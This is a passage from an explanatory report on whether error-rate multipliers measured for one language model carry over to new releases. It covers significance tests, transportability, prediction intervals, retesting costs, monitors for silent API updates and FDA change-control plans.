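In the toxicity tests, text-davinci-002 made 197 errors out of 1,000 with the simple prompt and 413 with the instruction last. For gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the counts were 329 and 255. The logarithms of the two error ratios are 0.74 and −0.25, a difference of about 1.0. The standard error *s* is about 0.10, so *z* is about 9.7, far more than chance would produce. The change between the March and June 2023 chat models is smaller, with a *z* of about 3.3. Ma and colleagues' data contain ten pairs of models and three prompt changes, which gives 30 possible comparisons on this dataset. An analyst who searched them all should require a *z* of about 3.1 or more, and the March-to-June change only just passes.

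The formula treats the four error counts as independent samples, but all the models labelled the same comments. If a comment mislabelled under one prompt tends to be mislabelled under the other, the true standard error is usually smaller than the formula's estimate, and the test is too cautious. Resampling avoids this assumption. The analyst draws 1,000 comments at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates both multipliers. After 10,000 draws, the analyst checks whether the middle 95% of the differences between the multipliers includes zero. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) applies the same idea to rankings. For each draw, it scores every model on the same prompts and ranks the models again, then reports how often each model keeps its place.

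A multiplier can change between models on one dataset and stay the same on another. On the 174 GitHub discussions, text-davinci-002 made 28 errors with the simple prompt and 22 with the instruction last, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 made 31 and 24. The multipliers are 0.79 and 0.77, and *z* for the difference is practically zero. This agreement is weak evidence, because with a standard error of 0.36, only a change of about twofold or more would have been significant.

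Detecting smaller changes requires observing many errors. For an 80% chance of noticing that a multiplier has grown from 2 to 3, a tester needs about 135 baseline errors from each model. At a baseline error rate of 1%, that is 13,500 tasks per model under each condition.

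## Estimating a multiplier for a new model: carry over, widen or measure again

When a new model replaces an old one, a risk analyst can reuse the old multiplier, reuse it with a wide range around it, or measure it again.

Reusing an old multiplier unchanged is more defensible than the failed forecasts make it look. Analysts often need a figure before anyone can test the new model, and leaving the condition out amounts to assuming a multiplier of 1. Other parts of a risk model may also be far less certain. In the Halden study, human reliability analysts' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, so a multiplier that is off by a factor of two may hardly matter. Reuse also sometimes works, as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when instructions came over several turns.

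But an analyst who reuses a multiplier gets no warning when it is wrong for the new model. In the toxicity tests, putting the instruction last had a multiplier of 0.78, and applying it to the next model gave a worse forecast than assuming no effect.

### When an effect holds in another population

Medical researchers have the same problem when they run a trial in one city and want to use the result in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a result can legitimately be transferred, a property they call transportability. They criticise earlier writers for mostly listing threats to generalisation and seldom stating the assumptions that would justify it.

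In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result doesn't apply there. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, the researchers can reweight it:

**effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)**

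The researchers don't need a second trial, but they need to know that age is what alters the effect and how old New Yorkers are.

The formula works well for a single language model that gets a new mix of tasks. Suppose the insurer from the first section keeps its old model, but disputed claims rise from a fifth of the total to a half. These numbers are invented:

| Claims | Errors alone | Errors in long files | Multiplier |
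|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Disputed | 6% | 24% | 4 |
| All, with 20% disputed | 2% | 6% | 3 |
| All, with 50% disputed | 3.5% | 12.75% | 3.6 |

Reusing the overall multiplier of 3 gives a forecast error rate of 10.5% in long files, and reweighting gives 12.75%. The insurer can reweight without a new test if it kept its old results separately for each type of claim.

The multiplier does not need reweighting if the condition becomes more or less common. Pearl and Bareinboim show that if two populations differ only in how likely people are to get the treatment, its effect is the same in both. If more claims arrive in long files next year, the insurer's overall error rate will rise, but the multiplier for long files will stay valid.

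Their second example shows how a proxy can mislead. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and skill differs between the cities. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers merely learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, the researchers have to adjust for it. The data on skill look the same either way, so they need outside knowledge to tell which is true. Model names and version numbers are also proxies. They accompany changes in training that may alter a multiplier, but two models with consecutive numbers can differ a lot or hardly at all.

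Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. They assume that unmarked mechanisms work the same way in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding from any such diagram whether the populations share enough for a result to transfer. If every mechanism is marked, nothing transfers, and researchers have to estimate the effect in the new population from scratch.

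A new release changes the network that turns an input into an answer. An analyst therefore has to mark the path from the condition to the error as one that may have changed, although reusing the old multiplier depends most on that path staying the same. Reuse is then justified only if the analyst can name the properties of the network that alter the effect and measure them in the new model.

### Which properties of a model would matter

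The experiments in earlier sections point to some factors that might play the role age plays in the example, but the evidence for each is at most suggestive.

| Property of the model | Effects it may alter | How an outsider could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error rate | All, since it limits the multiplier | Test on the reference setup |
| How often it reasons before answering | Step-by-step instruction, answer format | Length of replies, or reported reasoning tokens |
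| Text completion or chat | Position of the instruction | Developer's documentation |
| How literally it follows instructions | Prompts that leave requirements unstated | A small test with unstated requirements |
| Attention left for the relevant text | Long inputs with similar passages | Only with downloadable weights |
| Prompt formats in the training data | Format and wording | Usually impossible |

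Reasoning is the most promising candidate. It resembles the third example in Pearl and Bareinboim, where a drug affects a disease by changing a biological marker. Researchers can reweight the results by how often the marker appears under treatment in the new population. Similarly, an instruction to think step by step works largely by changing how often the model reasons, and an analyst can measure that from reply lengths without grading any answers.

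The formula in the section on step-by-step reasoning then gives the multiplier. It works even if the new model makes fewer errors overall, as long as the ratio between its error rates with and without reasoning is the same as the earlier model's.

However, that ratio varies by task. Forcing models to answer without reasoning multiplied their errors by 1.6 on yes-or-no questions and by 4.1 on open-ended maths, so an analyst would need a separate ratio for each type of question. Nobody seems to have checked whether the ratios hold from one release to the next.

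For the other conditions, the analyst knows too little about the causes to justify reusing a multiplier this way. The analyst can instead use a range based on how much past multipliers varied, which doesn't require understanding the causes.

### A range for the sixth model

Putting the instruction last multiplied the error rate by 2.10, 1.35, 1.10, 0.78 and 1.54 in the five GPT-3.5 models. A prediction interval uses this spread to estimate where a sixth model's multiplier will fall. It's wider than a confidence interval for the average, because one new model can be far from the average even if the average is known exactly.

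Multipliers are ratios, so the calculation uses their natural logarithms, which treat a doubling and a halving as equally large changes. The five logarithms are 0.74, 0.30, 0.10, −0.25 and 0.43. Their mean *m* is 0.264, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.30 (the geometric mean), and their standard deviation *s* is 0.37. For *k* models, the interval in logarithms is

***m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)**

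The value of *t* accounts for the standard deviation being estimated from only a few models. For a 95% interval from five models, *t* is 2.776 and the part after ± is 1.13. Converting back from logarithms gives a range of about 0.42 to 4.0 for a new model's multiplier. The confidence interval for the average multiplier is narrower, at 0.82 to 2.1.

If the sixth model gets 20% of the comments wrong when the instruction comes first, its forecast error rate when the instruction comes last is between 8% and 80%. The same calculation using the odds of an error, which can't produce a rate above 100%, gives 7% to 66%.

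We can check this policy by pretending that the fifth model hasn't come out yet. The first four multipliers range from 0.29 to 5.4, which includes the fifth's measured value of 1.54. The policy would have avoided the mistake of reusing 0.78, but the forecast error rate would have been anywhere from 9% to 100%, which rules out very little.

The range is wide because the models respond differently. Sampling error accounts for less than 5% of the variance among the five logarithms, so larger tests wouldn't narrow the range much. Testing more models would also help only a little, since even with an unlimited number that varied as much as these five, the range would be 0.63 to 2.7.

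The same method gives a useful range when the multiplier has been steady across a model family. From five Gemini Flash versions that graded search results with two prompts, it gives a range of 0.79 to 1.07 for the ratio between the prompts' error rates in a sixth version. With only three models, the range can be too wide to be useful. The three GLM releases had multipliers of 4.8, 2.1 and 1.2 for long inputs, which gives a range of 0.07 to 73 for a fourth release.

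The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The logarithms of the multipliers follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with five values.
- The models are independent draws, although consecutive releases from one developer have a lot in common.
- The sixth model does the same task on the same kind of items with the same reference prompt. On the GitHub discussions, several of the multipliers were quite different.
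- The next model resembles the last five.

I worry most about the last one, which statistics can't fix. All five GPT-3.5 models date from before developers trained models to reason at length, so the spread among them is a poor guide to a model that was trained that way.

A narrower group of models would resemble the next one more closely but would contain fewer models. If the next model is a text-completion model, an analyst could use just the three completion models (2.10, 1.35 and 1.54). The standard deviation of their logarithms is only 0.23, but the range grows to between 0.53 and 5.0 because *t* rises to 4.3 with only three values. The grouping is also suspect because it was chosen after seeing the results.

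A wide range is probably most useful for deciding whether to test. The insurer can tolerate 20 costly errors a year, which allows a multiplier of up to 4 on a baseline of 0.5%. If the whole range for long files is well below 4, the insurer can approve the new model and spend its testing budget elsewhere. If the range includes 4, it has to test.

### Measuring again

Testing the new model avoids assuming that it resembles the old ones. The test needs a fixed, dated version of the model and a record of everything else that could affect the result, including the temperature, reasoning effort, surrounding software and hosting company. The tester runs the same items under the reference setup and under the condition. Mixing the two sets of runs in random order is better than finishing one before starting the other, because an unannounced update halfway through would otherwise look like an effect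 of the condition. If the old model is still available, the tester runs it on the same items too.

The items should also be separate from those the team used to improve its prompts, or the baseline will look better than performance in use. Tripathi and colleagues built their 110 questions partly because Tursio's older tests protected only the current workload.

The team should decide before the test what counts as a change. The *z* test in the previous section will seldom find a significant difference when the sample is small, even if the multiplier has changed. A safer rule is to treat the multiplier as unchanged only if the confidence interval for the ratio of new to old lies entirely within a margin, such as a factor of 1.5 either way. For a multiplier of about 2, this takes at least 70 baseline errors from each model, even if the two measured multipliers are identical.

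A team making a yes-or-no decision may not need the multiplier. The insurer, for example, wants to know whether the new model gets fewer than 2% of long files wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, testing about 1,300 long files gives the insurer an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 2%. Detecting that a multiplier has grown from 2 to 3 takes far more testing, about 27,000 tasks under each condition when the baseline error rate is 0.5%.

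The smaller test has a modest computing cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for GPT-4.1. At that price, reading 1,300 files of 128,000 tokens costs about $500, and reading 27,000 costs about $10,000. Tursio uses roughly 6,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per question, so one run of its 110 questions would cost a little over $3.

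Staff time costs far more, because someone has to know the right answer to every item. Tripathi and colleagues still check their questions by hand. A team can reuse the items for the next release, so it does most of this work only once.

The withdrawal of old models limits how long a measurement is useful. Tursio had a year's notice before its first model, GPT-4-32k, was withdrawn, but three months' notice for the next one. Ma and colleagues describe users of text-davinci-003, who had about four months between the release of its replacement in September 2023 and the old model's planned retirement in January 2024. A team that starts collecting test items after such a notice may lose the old model before it can compare the two models.

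A new release is only one reason to test again. These triggers would cover most of the cases in earlier sections:

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| New release | Reference setup and every important condition, on both models |
| New surrounding software or reasoning setting | The same, on the current model with old and new settings |
| Sign of a silent update | Reference setup and the worst condition, then the rest if either has changed |
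| New mix of tasks | Nothing, if the old results are available by task type and can be reweighted |
| Notice of withdrawal | The old model, on any items it hasn't yet seen |

### Noticing a silent update

A team can't retest after an update it doesn't know about, and running a full test every day would be expensive. Researchers have therefore built cheap monitors that only detect whether a model's output has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a hypothesis test in which the monitor should raise few false alarms, miss few real changes and cost little.

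Chauvin and colleagues send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so their monitor compares averages over several requests. To estimate how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed, it repeatedly shuffles the old and new samples together and compares random halves.

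At GPT-4.1 prices, checking every hour this way costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour. Across 290 deliberately altered models, the cheaper method was only slightly better overall at telling an altered model from the original, but it detected much smaller changes, down to a single step of extra training. Its main limitation is that many endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) don't return the probabilities. Only 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did.

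They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, the monitor flagged 36 likely changes in about 31 combined years of endpoint tracking, or a little more than one per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. Nobody outside the companies can confirm how many of these changes were real.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only ordinary text replies. It collects 800 short replies to a fixed set of prompts and compares them with an earlier baseline set. It adds up the evidence across checks, declares a change when the total passes a threshold, and then makes the newest set the baseline. In the paper's own tests, the monitor detected a new model version, a different serving program and coarser rounding of the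 model's numbers at the next hourly check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

The monitor also detected large differences between companies hosting the same open model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025 nearly every check of DeepInfra's version triggered an alarm, while the version hosted by the model's developer, Moonshot, never did. In December the host Parasail confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to other hardware after a machine failed. A multiplier measured at one host may therefore be wrong at another.

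An alarm from either monitor shows only that the output has changed, and a single step of extra training will rarely alter a multiplier enough to matter. The alarm is a reason to rerun a small test, as in the table above. If an endpoint triggers an alarm at nearly every check, no measurement on it describes a fixed model, and the simplest solution is to change hosts.

### Medical devices that learn

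The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates products whose learned components change after approval. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer get a set of changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA pointed out in a webinar that the law covers all types of device, not just software.

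The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers of devices that use AI describe their planned changes, set out how they will develop and test them, and assess the benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition recommends the same three parts. The recommendations aren't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from it generally can't lawfully sell the device, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

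Several of the recommendations would also suit a risk analyst. The manufacturer sets its pass marks in advance. If an update fails, the manufacturer records the failure, doesn't release the update, and may repeat the test only if the cause is unrelated to the plan. The FDA also wants each new version tested against both the previous version and the original, to prevent a slow decline in which each update is only slightly worse than the last. If an analyst accepts any multiplier within a factor of 1.3 of the previous one, three updates could more than double it without a failed test.

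In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. The manufacturer must show that false alarms drop significantly and that the share of real emergencies detected stays within a set margin of the original device's. The margin rule for multipliers sets the same burden of proof. The example also treats false alarms and misses separately, which the toxicity tests showed to be important.

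Another example comes close to testing an operating condition. A program that analyses photographs of skin lesions was validated with one camera, and its manufacturer wants to allow other phones and tablets. Before updating the label, the manufacturer must show that performance with each new camera is statistically equivalent to the baseline. Using a thermal camera that isn't in the plan requires a new submission.

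The approach fits purchased language models less well. A device manufacturer decides when to retrain its own model and what to change, so it can describe the changes in advance. A company that rents a language model doesn't know what the developer will change next, and doesn't always know when. It can still write the test and the pass marks in advance, and it can choose a dated version so that it updates on its own schedule. The FDA's recommendations also cover performance overall and for particular groups of patients, but not condition multipliers. A device could therefore pass every test while the ratio between its error rates in bad and good conditions doubled, as long as both rates stayed within the limits. That would be fine for most safety purposes, because harm to patients depends on the error rates themselves.

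Human reliability analysts don't seem to have a comparable duty to check their multipliers. The nuclear industry trains and licenses its operators, but it doesn't have to test whether a poor interface still multiplies their errors by ten. People have no version number to prompt a new test. Even when a plant replaces its control room panels with screens on a known date, the analyst can keep using the old multiplier.
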